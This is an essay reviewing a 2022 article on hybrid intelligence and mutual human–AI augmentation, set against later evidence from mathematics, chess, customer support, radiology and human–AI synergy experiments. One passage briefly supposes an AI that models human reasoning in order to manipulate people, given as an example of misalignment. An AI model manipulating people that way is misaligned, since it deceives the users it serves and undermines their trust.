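# Jarrahi, Lutz and Newlands on Hybrid Intelligence through Mutual Augmentation

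## How does the paper distinguish human from artificial intelligence?

In mutual augmentation, people and artificial intelligence (AI) improve each other through continued interaction. Mohammad Hossein Jarrahi, Christoph Lutz and Gemma Newlands set out the idea in 2022 in "Artificial intelligence, human intelligence and hybrid intelligence based on mutual augmentation", a short article in the journal *Big Data & Society*. They call the result of this interaction hybrid intelligence. The article is conceptual, and they argue from definitions, examples and other people's research without collecting data of their own.

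Jarrahi, Lutz and Newlands all study how people use technology rather than how engineers build it. Jarrahi is an information scientist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. In *An Unexpected Colleague*, a profile for the university, LaFaro (2024) places him in the "sociotechnical tradition", which examines a technology together with the organisation that adopts it. Lutz has a background in sociology and has worked at BI Norwegian Business School in Oslo since 2016, according to the school's *Employee Interview #1 Christoph Lutz*. Newlands is an organisational sociologist who moved from BI to the Oxford Internet Institute in 2022, according to the University of Zurich's *Gemma Newlands*.

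Jarrahi, Lutz and Newlands begin by complaining that the term "AI" is used too loosely. Vendors attach it to all sorts of software for marketing reasons, academics and politicians adapt it to their own interests, and the people who have to buy or regulate the technology end up with a false picture of it. The paper's main example is a finding by the investment firm MMC Ventures that 40% of European startups presented as AI companies made no material use of AI. According to MMC's *The State of AI 2019* (2019), the firm reviewed 2,830 purported AI startups in 13 European countries and found evidence of AI material to the business in 1,580 of them. MMC calls that approximately 60%, though it is nearer 56%. Finding no evidence of AI at the other startups is also weaker than finding evidence that they didn't use it. And the startups had often not chosen the label. The Quint, relaying a Forbes report,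 notes that third-party analytics sites were often responsible for it. The survey is therefore poor evidence that the companies were lying, but it is good evidence that people used the term loosely in 2019, which is all the paper needs to show.

### Three areas and a definition

Jarrahi, Lutz and Newlands define AI by comparing it with human intelligence. In the article's only figure, a yellow area represents human intelligence, and an overlapping blue area represents AI that differs in kind from human intelligence or outperforms it, such as software that looks for fraud across more transactions than any team of people could read. The orange overlap represents hybrid intelligence.

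The overlap in the diagram represents the results of people and machines working on each other: AI that people train and correct, and people whose abilities AI extends. It does not represent abilities they share, as it would in an ordinary diagram of this type. The article speaks of two types of AI, but the colours don't sort AI systems into separate groups. A language model belongs in the orange area because it learns from human writing, but it may then do something no person has managed, which would also place it in the blue area.

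Jarrahi, Lutz and Newlands borrow their definition of intelligence from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 condensed some 70 earlier definitions into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Jarrahi and his colleagues then define AI as a system's ability to learn and reason from experience and to adapt to new situations. Legg and Hutter's definition covers only which goals an agent achieves and in how many settings. It therefore makes no difference whether the agent has a body, or a feel for the situation, unless this changes the results. The article does not draw this consequence, and several of its contrasts concern how people get their results.

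Jarrahi, Lutz and Newlands distinguish human from artificial intelligence partly by its breadth. People have general intelligence, so they can make sense of very different situations, and they can imagine and create. AI is "predominantly task-centered", meaning that it does extremely well on narrow tasks whose goals and measures of success someone can specify from outside. Jarrahi, Lutz and Newlands add that AI finds correlations in data but is less skilled than people at working out causes. People also think by analogy, applying what they learned in one situation to another with the same pattern of relations. When goals are vague, they can fall back on emotional and social intelligence and on intuition. Human intelligence is also embodied. Following the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, Jarrahi, Lutz and Newlands argue that it depends on a human brain, nervous system and senses, and that a system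 working only with abstract representations will fail to replicate it.

Much of this comes from an earlier article, *Artificial intelligence and the future of work*, in which Jarrahi (2018) describes three difficulties in organisational decisions. Complexity means too many variables, and AI's capacity for analysis helps people handle more of them. Uncertainty means unknown alternatives and outcomes, and equivocality means that the parties cannot agree on what to do. For both, Jarrahi relies on people's holistic and intuitive approach. LaFaro illustrates uncertainty with a company choosing between two investors, a startup that offers less money and more freedom, and an established corporation that pays more and sets conditions. AI can compare the offers on paper, but the owners will want to meet the people behind them. Jarrahi named the resulting partnership human–AI symbiosis, after the "man-computer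 symbiosis" that the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider proposed in 1960. The 2018 article is mostly about who should do what. The 2022 article adds that each side changes the other, and it broadens the contrast between two styles of decision into one between two kinds of intelligence.

### Tacit knowledge, human and machine

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people can use but cannot fully put into words. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, and the authors quote his 1966 statement that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how. The authors' example is a decision-maker who draws on long experience to balance the interests of several parties. They conclude that AI cannot replicate much of this knowledge because it is hard to express.

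That does not follow. Programmers cannot write down a rule that nobody can state, and this was a serious obstacle when AI consisted of hand-written rules. But a system that learns from examples does not need the rule. Software now recognises faces, though nobody ever wrote down how people do it. Jarrahi's own 2026 essay for the technology-services company Kyndryl, *Designing for human-AI symbiosis*, describes another counterexample, a customer-support system that learned from the practices of a software firm's best employees and offered suggestions to the less experienced. Such systems cannot learn from experience that leaves no trace in any data. There may be a great deal of it, but how much is an empirical question that Polanyi's formula does not settle.

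Jarrahi, Lutz and Newlands contrast human tacit knowledge with machine tacit knowledge, which is what an AI system has learned but cannot explain to people or pass on to other machines. A neural network may classify images correctly even though its developers cannot say what it relies on. The authors regard the mismatch between the two kinds of tacit knowledge as an important obstacle to symbiosis, since neither humans nor machines can explain their logic to the other. They overstate the difficulty of passing it on to other machines. An apprentice needs years to acquire a master's touch, whereas an engineer can copy a trained network to a second computer and get the same abilities, though still without an explanation of them.

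### Is human-level AI feasible, and is it sensible?

Jarrahi, Lutz and Newlands make their strongest claim near the end, that reaching human-level intelligence is "neither a sensible nor a feasible objective". Whether it is feasible depends on what machines can do, and there are now four more years of evidence on that, but whether it is sensible depends on what people should want from machines.

The evidence against "feasible" is strongest in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, conjectured in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a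 programming language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers. Few people had expected a proof so soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the forecasting site Metaculus had put the date in the 2040s as recently as July, and at about 2035 just before the announcement.

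A result from the previous month involved less human work. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a logical formula built from clauses of three terms each. Trying every assignment takes about $2^n$ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1999, held that every algorithm would still need exponential time, at least $2^{\delta n}$ steps in the worst case for some fixed $\delta > 0$. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refutes it. Because $o(n)$ grows more slowly than $n$, the new algorithm takes fewer than $2^{\delta n}$ steps on large enough formulas, however small $\delta$ is. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input.

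Jarrahi, Lutz and Newlands could reply that they never denied AI would surpass people at particular tasks, and that a proof is a very clear example of a goal someone else can define and check. But "task-centered" combines two ideas, that AI is narrow and that it needs a well-specified goal. The first has held up poorly. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), a member of staff asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026. Claude failed, but in the process it improved a longstanding lower bound on the fraction of the zeta function's zeros that obey the hypothesis, a problem nobody had set it. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), took the work as a sign that AI can do interesting research, beyond solving problems "that are fed into it".

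The second idea has held up better. Williams allows that the ability behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so models could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, sees the same proof as a warning of extreme danger, but in a passage that Mowshowitz reproduces, he expects the methods to extend to "anything you can definitely test". Though their forecasts are very different, both think the limit depends on whether someone can check the answer. Decisions with vague goals and quarrelling parties, which Jarrahi wrote about in 2018, mostly don't have answers that can be checked.

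In his own account, Alpöge writes that he had Claude and himself combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, then guided them both to the matching situation in the real problem, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Moving from a toy case to the real one by resemblance is the analogical thinking that the 2022 article credits to people. Claude did some of this too. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis in an easier setting, using an ingredient that is hard to find among the whole numbers, and Alpöge credits Claude with working out how long a chain of substitutes for that ingredient would have to be. People are therefore no longer the only ones who contribute analogies, although a person chose the direction in this case.

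The proofs also cast doubt on the idea of machine tacit knowledge. A Lean proof states every step explicitly, and machines can share it without loss. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that two independently written checkers accepted it. Human understanding is much further behind. Rubinstein's working guide for human readers runs to 265 pages and still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. Anthropic's page for the 3-SAT paper carries the label "Human understanding: some parts". Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, told Fortune (2026) that one could check that an earlier AI result was correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". In these cases the machine's output is fully explicit and people still cannot follow it. This obstacle differs from the one Jarrahi, Lutz and Newlands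 describe, and better documentation from the machine may not remove it.

The same generation of models still fails on some easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that people find straightforward, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required a correct answer every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with these than with text. The researchers chose prompts partly because a failure on them would be surprising, so these figures do not give an error rate for ordinary use, but they do show that a model capable of excellent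 work can be unreliable on very simple tasks. The gap between people and models may have closed on text-only questions. On the website of SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning on which nine people averaged 83.7%, the statement that people outperform every model is now struck out.

Some of the contrasts have therefore held up better than others. The claims that AI is narrow, cannot reason by analogy and cannot acquire what people cannot express have weakened most. This evidence leaves open the claim about causes, because a proof involves no inference from data to causes. People keep their advantage with vague goals for now. Embodiment still describes how people think, and the trouble with pictures is compatible with it, but a difference in how people and AI work does not imply a limit on what either can do. The article also missed a contrast that matters in practice, reliability on easy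 tasks. In *Designing for human-AI symbiosis*, Jarrahi credits people with contextual judgement, ethical reasoning, tacit knowledge and the ability to revise goals, but does not list causal reasoning or analogy. He credits AI with scale, speed, pattern recognition and "tireless consistency", though the last of these fits poorly with what Kelly and colleagues measured.

Jarrahi, Lutz and Newlands therefore claimed more than they could support with "feasible". Current models do not match people at everything, but none of the contrasts shows that a machine never will. "Sensible" is easier to defend, provided it does not depend on "feasible". Part of its appeal in 2022 was surely that pursuing the impossible wastes effort, and that reason no longer holds. The remaining reason is that a machine that supplies what people lack is more useful to them than one that imitates what they already have.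 One can hold that view whatever machines turn out to be capable of.

Mutual augmentation requires much less than the contrasts the article lists, only that each side has something the other can use at a given moment. The difference between them need not be deep or permanent. Progress in AI affects the two directions of augmentation differently. People can keep improving AI only if they still have something to add, and they added nothing to the discovery of the core 3-SAT algorithm. AI can improve people even when it is stronger than they are, as long as they understand enough of what it produces to learn from it.

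## How do humans and AI augment each other in this account?

Jarrahi, Lutz and Newlands describe mutual augmentation as running in two directions. In human-augmented AI, people train AI and keep improving it through their input. In augmented human intelligence, AI extends a person's abilities by supporting them without replacing them. In their examples, data workers and search users improve AI, while chess grandmasters and users of digital assistants benefit from it. Their account doesn't require these two groups to overlap, which is the main difficulty with the word "mutual".

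### How people improve AI

The most familiar human contribution is training data. Software that finds tumours in scans, for example, has usually learned from scans that doctors labelled. Jarrahi, Lutz and Newlands argue that AI depends on such work more often than its developers like to admit. They cite Newlands' 2021 research, which found that vendors may hide the human labour behind their AI services from investors and clients for strategic reasons. They also cite Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, who wrote in 2019 about people performing tasks that software cannot do alone. Some people contribute without knowing it, such as users of Google's search engine, who also help to train it. Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi use the word "heteromation" for systems that look automatic but depend on human labour.

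Some of this labour improves the AI, while some only completes tasks the AI cannot do. Suppose a company sells software that reads receipts, and workers type in the ones it cannot read. The service depends on these workers, but the software improves only if someone uses their typing to train it. Jarrahi, Lutz and Newlands define human-augmented AI by continuous improvement, whereas heteromation requires only that the system depend on human labour. Hidden labour is therefore good evidence that AI services need people, but weaker evidence that the AI is learning from them.

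AI can also improve without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which the article discusses as a subject for future research, learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. Engineers designed it, but nobody showed it a game or corrected its moves. This works in chess because the rules determine who has won, so the system can learn from each result without a human judging its play.

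Today's leading language models fall somewhere in between. They learn first from text, most of it written by people. Developers then train them further, partly on people's ratings of their answers and partly on problems whose answers a computer can check. A model can practise on checkable problems without a person marking each attempt, so it needs people less in areas like mathematics and programming than in areas where quality is a matter of judgement. Developers seldom publish the proportions of each kind of training, so it is hard to measure how much the models still depend on people. Even in chess, language models learn a good deal from people. In their survey of recent chess research, *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) point out that public text is full of opening theory, annotated games and discussion. Researchers therefore test the models on unfamiliar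 positions and altered rules to find out how much of their apparent skill is memory.

### How AI improves people

Jarrahi, Lutz and Newlands give personal assistants as an example of AI augmenting humans, since they filter and sort information but leave decisions to the user. Their more interesting example is Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, who said that working with a machine let him concentrate on strategy while it did the calculation.

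That division of labour suited a particular period. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, a player who won the North American Invitational in 1996 recalls that the chess engines then available to the public were too weak to influence play much. In 1998, Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults an engine during the game. Human–machine teams known as centaurs competed in "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024), they outperformed both the best humans and the best machines. The players said they could tell where they had an advantage over their program, although it was already stronger than any human.

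Engines have since become much stronger. Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that a person who overrules a far superior engine is much more likely to spoil its move than improve it. They draw on a 2023 study by Krakowski and colleagues of chess tournaments, which found that ordinary chess ability predicts results less well once strong engines take part, while skill at selecting and configuring engines starts to matter. A human partner may therefore still contribute, more before the game than during it, by choosing and configuring engines rather than by supplying the strategic judgement that Kasparov described.

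Shoresh is more hopeful about the value of human-like moves. He built simulated teams from Maia, a network that imitates human players, and Leela, an engine that learned by self-play, and found that the teams had high potential to outperform their individual members. Another network learned to recognise which of the two had the advantage, and did so better than a human expert's method. The result suggests that human-like moves are sometimes worth choosing, but because every team member was a program, it leaves open whether a human player could tell when to choose them.

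### A stricter definition

The 2022 definition of hybrid intelligence depends little on whether the human partner still adds anything, but the earlier definition it cites depends on this a great deal. *Hybrid Intelligence* (Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues, 2019) requires people and AI to pursue complex goals together, to get better results than either could separately, and to "continuously improve by learning from each other". Both the whole system and each of its members must improve over time.

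Ciancarini and Pareschi give notation that makes the requirement about results precise. Let $P(H)$ be a person's performance alone, $P(A)$ the AI's performance alone and $P(H+A)$ their performance together. Human augmentation, as experimenters use the term, means that

$$P(H+A) > P(H).$$

Synergy means that

$$P(H+A) > \max\{P(H), P(A)\}.$$

Dellermann and colleagues' 2019 definition of hybrid intelligence requires synergy. Jarrahi, Lutz and Newlands take the term from them in their 2022 article but don't require synergy. A club chess player who copies a modern engine's moves plays far better than before but no better than the engine, so the player is augmented without synergy. The pair could count as hybrid intelligence under the 2022 article if they keep interacting, but not under the 2019 definition.

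The stricter definition has the advantage that a system can fail to meet it, whereas the looser one excludes very little, since most useful software extends somebody's abilities. However, the stricter definition poorly fits the main example that Dellermann and colleagues give for it. This is AlphaGo, a DeepMind system for the board game Go, which learned from the moves of human experts and then beat world-class players with moves that none of them had imagined. Professionals changed their style as a result. The people and the machine learned from each other, but they never played as a team, so there was no joint performance to compare with anything.

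Ciancarini and Pareschi call this kind of relation "diachronic". The machine contributes to a person's competence, and the person later decides without it. When the outcome is how much a person has learned, the AI has no score on that measure, so synergy is undefined. The 2022 definition fits such cases better because it requires only that each side improve through the other.

### Can people learn from AlphaZero?

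Jarrahi, Lutz and Newlands suggested that human players might learn from systems like AlphaZero, but left the question to future research. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues have since tested this with four grandmasters in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

They first searched AlphaZero's internal representations for concepts, which are patterns in the network's activity that correspond to recurring ideas about a position. They kept a concept only if it contained information missing from human games and another network could learn it. The grandmasters solved a set of positions unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the same concepts, and then solved new positions. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points according to the 2023 preprint.

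The study tested only four players and compared each with his own earlier score, so practice may explain some of the smaller gains. It also measured performance on selected positions, which doesn't show whether the players would win more games. Still, it is direct evidence that some of the best human players can learn from a machine trained without any human games.

Jarrahi, Lutz and Newlands write that AI systems can progress only if humans and AI complement each other "with mutual understanding", a condition they set for augmentation in either direction. Machines must better understand how people reason and operate, which they call AI alignment. People must become more aware of how machines reach decisions, which they call AI literacy. Tacit knowledge on each side makes this understanding harder to achieve.

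This is a narrow use of "alignment", which usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. A system that modeled human reasoning very well and used that model to manipulate people would be aligned in the article's sense but badly misaligned in the usual one.

Research on chess networks suggests that humans and AI share some concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be recovered from the network, although it had never seen a human game. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which are responsible for its superior play. The layers people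 could learn the most from may therefore be the hardest for them to interpret.

Yet the grandmasters learned by studying AlphaZero's moves, and nobody had to translate its reasoning into words. AlphaZero had become superhuman without any model of how people think. Mutual understanding probably helps a great deal, but "only if" is too strong. The experiment did need researchers who could find suitable lessons inside the network.

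### Customer support

In chess, people learned from a machine that had learned on its own. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) describes a software company where people and AI augmented each other. The company sells business software to small American firms, and its support agents, most of them in the Philippines, answer customers' technical questions by chat. An outside AI firm supplied an assistant based on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. The assistant suggested replies and relevant documents, which the agents were free to ignore.

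The AI firm trained the assistant on past conversations labelled with their outcomes, and gave extra weight to those of top performers. The assistant could then learn some of the agents' tacit knowledge, such as when to ask another question and how to calm an angry customer.

The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so at any given time some agents had it and others did not. The full data cover 5,172 agents and about 3 million chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the effect with the regression

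$$y_{it} = \delta_t + \alpha_i + \beta\,AI_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \epsilon_{it}.$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the performance of agent $i$ in month $t$, and $AI_{it}$ equals 1 once that agent has the assistant. The term $\delta_t$ accounts for whatever affects everyone in a given month, such as tax season, $\alpha_i$ for lasting differences between agents, and $X_{it}$ for time in the job. The coefficient $\beta$ is the effect of access, provided that agents with and without the assistant would otherwise have followed similar trends. Agents who later received the assistant were already more productive than those who never did. Adding the terms for individual agents and their experience lowers the estimated gain from 24% to 15%, or 0.30 more resolved problems per hour.

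The least skilled fifth of agents had the largest productivity gain, 36%. The most skilled fifth showed no significant change in productivity, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. New agents with the assistant performed as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. Weaker agents also came to word their messages more like stronger agents, which is consistent with the assistant passing on the stronger agents' habits. Agents who had used the assistant for a few months stayed faster when it broke down, so some of the improvement seems to have come from learning.

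A later experiment found similar gains and losses. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some of Alibaba's customer-service agents an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Weaker agents again gained most, while among the top fifth, customer ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem. These top agents used the assistant less than their colleagues did, so Ni and colleagues doubt that overreliance was the cause. They suspect that the assistant disrupted the way the best agents handle several chats at once. Because agents were assigned at random, this is stronger evidence about who gains than the gradual rollout at the software company, but it does not show whose work the assistant learned from.

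### Radiology

*How AI Helps to Compile Human Intelligence* (Pieper and Gleasure, 2025) describes a similar division in German hospitals and clinics. Pieper and Gleasure conducted 24 interviews about a Siemens Healthineers program that marks possible abnormalities on chest X-rays. Radiologists used it, as did internists and surgeons, who often had to read X-rays themselves at night or when no radiologist was free.

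The radiologists did much of the work of improving the program. An early version was surprisingly poor at detecting a collapsed lung. After long discussions with radiologists, the developers found that it was mistaking the tubes used to treat the condition for part of the patient's body, and they corrected the error. In this case, progress did depend on people understanding what the program was doing. But the program did not learn directly from its users. The developers decided what to change and updated it twice a year.

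The other doctors seem to have benefited more. The program drew their attention to what a specialist would look for and helped them decide when to call one. Radiologists appreciated a second look when they were tired, for example after dozens of scans, because a small nodule is then easy to miss. But one of them thought it marked something harmless in up to 80% of cases, and a trainee expected to need it less with experience. Some interviewees also worried that future doctors would rely on it and never learn to read the images themselves. These findings come from what doctors and developers reported, and Pieper and Gleasure did not measure whether diagnoses became more accurate.

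### Who improves the AI, and who benefits?

These cases support an objection to the word "mutual". At the software company, the best agents supplied the most valuable examples and gained the least. In the German study, radiologists corrected a program that was more useful to other doctors. Data workers are a more extreme case, since they may never use the product they help to build. Dellermann, Calma and colleagues allow for this in *The Future of Human-AI Collaboration* (2021), noting that people may train an image classifier without being involved in the end solution.

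Jarrahi, Lutz and Newlands could answer that "mutual" describes humans and AI in general and doesn't mean that every contributor benefits. That is a fair reading, and experts have always taught people who benefited more than they did. But an expert who trains a colleague usually knows it and is often paid for it. Managers at the software company told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that bonuses made up an estimated 20% to 40% of an agent's pay, and that firms commonly raise their targets when too many agents reach them. If the company did this, its best agents would have helped to train a system that made their own bonuses harder to earn. The company, meanwhile, could have handled the same number of problems with about 12% fewer working hours.

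The asymmetry could eventually harm the AI as well. The top agents followed more and more of the assistant's suggestions, even though these slightly lowered the quality of their conversations. If they stop finding their own solutions, later versions of the assistant will have less to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no such decline, but they studied only a short period.

How unevenly people benefit also depends on where the AI's ability comes from. An assistant that imitates the best agents can bring others closer to their level, but the best agents can learn little from it. Grandmasters could learn something new from AlphaZero because it had not learned from them. As AI comes to rely less on human examples, experts may gain more from it, though they will contribute less to it.

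Jarrahi, Lutz and Newlands partly answer this in their research agenda. On augmented human intelligence, they ask who benefits, and who is left out or suffers through discrimination or lack of access. They also ask how much people should trust such systems, what AI literacy consists of, and what happens to users' privacy. On human-augmented AI, they want researchers to trace the labour that goes into a system from its development to its retirement. These are good questions, but Jarrahi, Lutz and Newlands ask about benefits only for the people AI is meant to help. To find out whether those who improve an AI system get anything from it, researchers would also have to follow the same people through both halves of the agenda.

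Brynjolfsson and colleagues come closer to this when they suggest that firms may need to pay people for contributing to a model's training. One manager told them that some contact centres already have their most skilled workers review the AI's suggestions and write better ones, which at least makes the contribution part of the job.

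## Do people perform and learn better with AI?

The idea that people and AI augment each other can mean that a person does better with AI than alone (human augmentation) or, more strongly, that the pair also does better than the AI alone (synergy). Jarrahi, Lutz and Newlands don't require synergy, but one would expect it if each partner supplies what the other lacks.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right 55% of the time, an AI alone was right 73% of the time, and people who saw the AI's prediction before deciding were right 69% of the time. Seeing the prediction therefore raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but they were still 4 points less accurate than the AI alone.

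The same researchers also ran the experiment with pictures of birds. People alone were right 81% of the time and the AI alone 73%, but together they reached 90%, so the combination achieved synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling the AI.

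### What the experiments show on average

Vaccaro and colleagues compare such different tasks using Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Their 2024 meta-analysis combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI that classified or predicted things. Pairs outperformed people alone ($g = 0.64$) but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone ($g = -0.23$). As with the birds, the pair tended to beat both the person and the AI when the person was better alone ($g = 0.46$), but it did worse than the AI when the AI was better alone ($g = -0.54$).

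Generative AI has not changed this so far, even though people can question a chatbot or work on a draft with it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with an almost entirely new set of studies. AI agents search for the papers, screen them and extract the data, and they will keep adding new papers. The version of 26 October 2026 covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Pairs again outperformed people alone ($g = 0.53$, 95% CI 0.45 to 0.61) but did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone ($g = -0.35$, 95% CI −0.52 to −0.18).

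The figure for synergy is based on much less evidence than the figure for augmentation. Most experimenters do not test the AI alone, so only 171 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, allow the comparison. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments, the shortfall shrank to −0.20. The method may also exaggerate the shortfall a little, because the baseline is whichever scored higher in the experiment, the human or the AI, and in a small study that higher score may have been luck.

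Results also vary widely between experiments. An estimated 92.9% of the variation for augmentation and 93.8% for synergy reflects real differences rather than chance (the $I^2$ statistic), so the averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace.

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for features that might explain the variation. People gained most from AI when it was better at the task than they were. AI outperformed people by a large margin in tasks where they chose among fixed options, but the two performed about equally when they had to create something. People also gained more when the AI gave explanations, although explanations had made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis.

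Pairs did better on both augmentation and synergy when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is the most encouraging result for Jarrahi, whose 2018 article was mostly about how to divide work between them. In 2024 only three experiments had assigned separate parts in advance, too few to tell whether doing so helped. But the new result for synergy is not very strong ($p = 0.031$), and Vaccaro and colleagues describe these analyses as exploratory. They tested many features one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the labour may differ from the rest in other ways.

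They list other limits too. They included only peer-reviewed papers in English, and they had to put speed, accuracy and creative quality on one scale. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, so some small studies with disappointing results may never have been published. The AI agents may have made mistakes, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Peer review also takes time, so many of the experiments probably used models much weaker than today's. If the 2024 pattern still holds, stronger models will help people more and make synergy harder to achieve.

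### Why a pair does worse than the AI alone

A person who combined all the evidence perfectly would never do worse with an AI than the AI does alone, because they could follow the AI whenever it was more reliable. So when a person and an AI together do worse than the AI alone, at least part of the cause must be how the person uses the AI's answers.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model one way this can happen. People may treat the AI's agreement as new evidence when it only repeats what they already believed, a mistake known as correlation neglect. Zewe (2026), in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, gives the example of a radiologist who assumes the AI's agreement confirms a wrong diagnosis. That agreement is weak evidence if both relied on the same misleading shadow in the scan.

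In the model, the person and the AI each have several pieces of evidence, or cues, about a yes-or-no question. Adding up the cues gives a score for each, $\ell_H$ for the person and $\ell_A$ for the AI, which is positive when the evidence favours "yes". A person who ignores the overlap between them answers "yes" when

$$\ell_H + \beta\,\ell_A > 0.$$

Here $\beta$ is the person's trust in the AI, and $\beta = 1$ gives the AI's score full weight. Any cue that the person and the AI share then counts twice, as does any error in it.

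Suppose a doctor has ten equally informative cues and is right 84% of the time alone. An AI has only five of the same cues. If the doctor adds its score to her own at full weight, the model's formula puts her accuracy at about 83%. If the AI had five new cues instead, her accuracy would rise to about 89%. The AI alone is equally accurate in both cases, so its value to the doctor depends on how much it adds to what she already has. In this example, overlap lowers her accuracy by about one point, but the larger loss is the improvement of about five points that she misses.

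Kong and colleagues then applied the model to ChatBench, a data set in which people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then after seeing an AI's response. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. People working with OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 85%, but GPT-4o alone reached 88%.

People mostly trusted the AI too little, giving its evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it 70% of the time. A simulated rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right followed it 92% of the time and raised accuracy by 2.6 points, almost to the level of the AI alone. Distrust explains this failure better than correlation neglect (double-counting shared evidence), though correlation neglect may explain failures elsewhere. The AI's evidence overlapped little with people's own, and the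 data rule out that people ignored the overlap completely.

People did contribute something when the AI was weaker. With Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model, the simulated rule did 1.4 points worse than the real participants. Kong and colleagues think this is because people could read the AI's reasoning and judge whether it made sense, while the rule used only two numbers.

In an earlier paper, *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) conclude from a similar model that AI alone will eventually outperform a person working with AI if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. The conclusion depends heavily on the second condition, and most experiments give people little chance to get better at using AI.

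### Do experiments let people learn?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice, and participants never found out whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers had any condition in which participants were told the correct answers. Without this feedback, people can hardly learn when to trust the AI.

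Studies with feedback tended to report higher synergy ($g = 0.12$) than those without it ($g = -0.17$), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. Synergy was then clearly negative without feedback ($g = -0.31$), while the estimate with feedback was positive but uncertain ($g = 0.30$). An explanation may make a wrong answer more persuasive unless people can find out that it was wrong.

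None of the experiments varied feedback at random, so Berger and colleagues' evidence is only correlational. It is still a good reason not to judge mutual augmentation, which involves continued interaction, by the negative averages. But learning to use an AI does not always lead to synergy. In three studies with more detailed data, people gradually learned to agree with an AI that was better than they were, provided they had useful signals to learn from. This brings the pair closer to the AI's level, but to do better than the AI, people also have to learn where it fails.

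### What happens to people's skills?

Continued interaction with AI may also make people worse at working alone. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish endoscopy centres that introduced software to flag adenomas, a type of precancerous growth, during colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues compared procedures that doctors performed without the software in the three months before and after its introduction. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that each doctor had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies.

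The study was observational, so the patients in the two periods may have differed, or detection may have changed for some reason unrelated to AI. The estimated drop of 6 points is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

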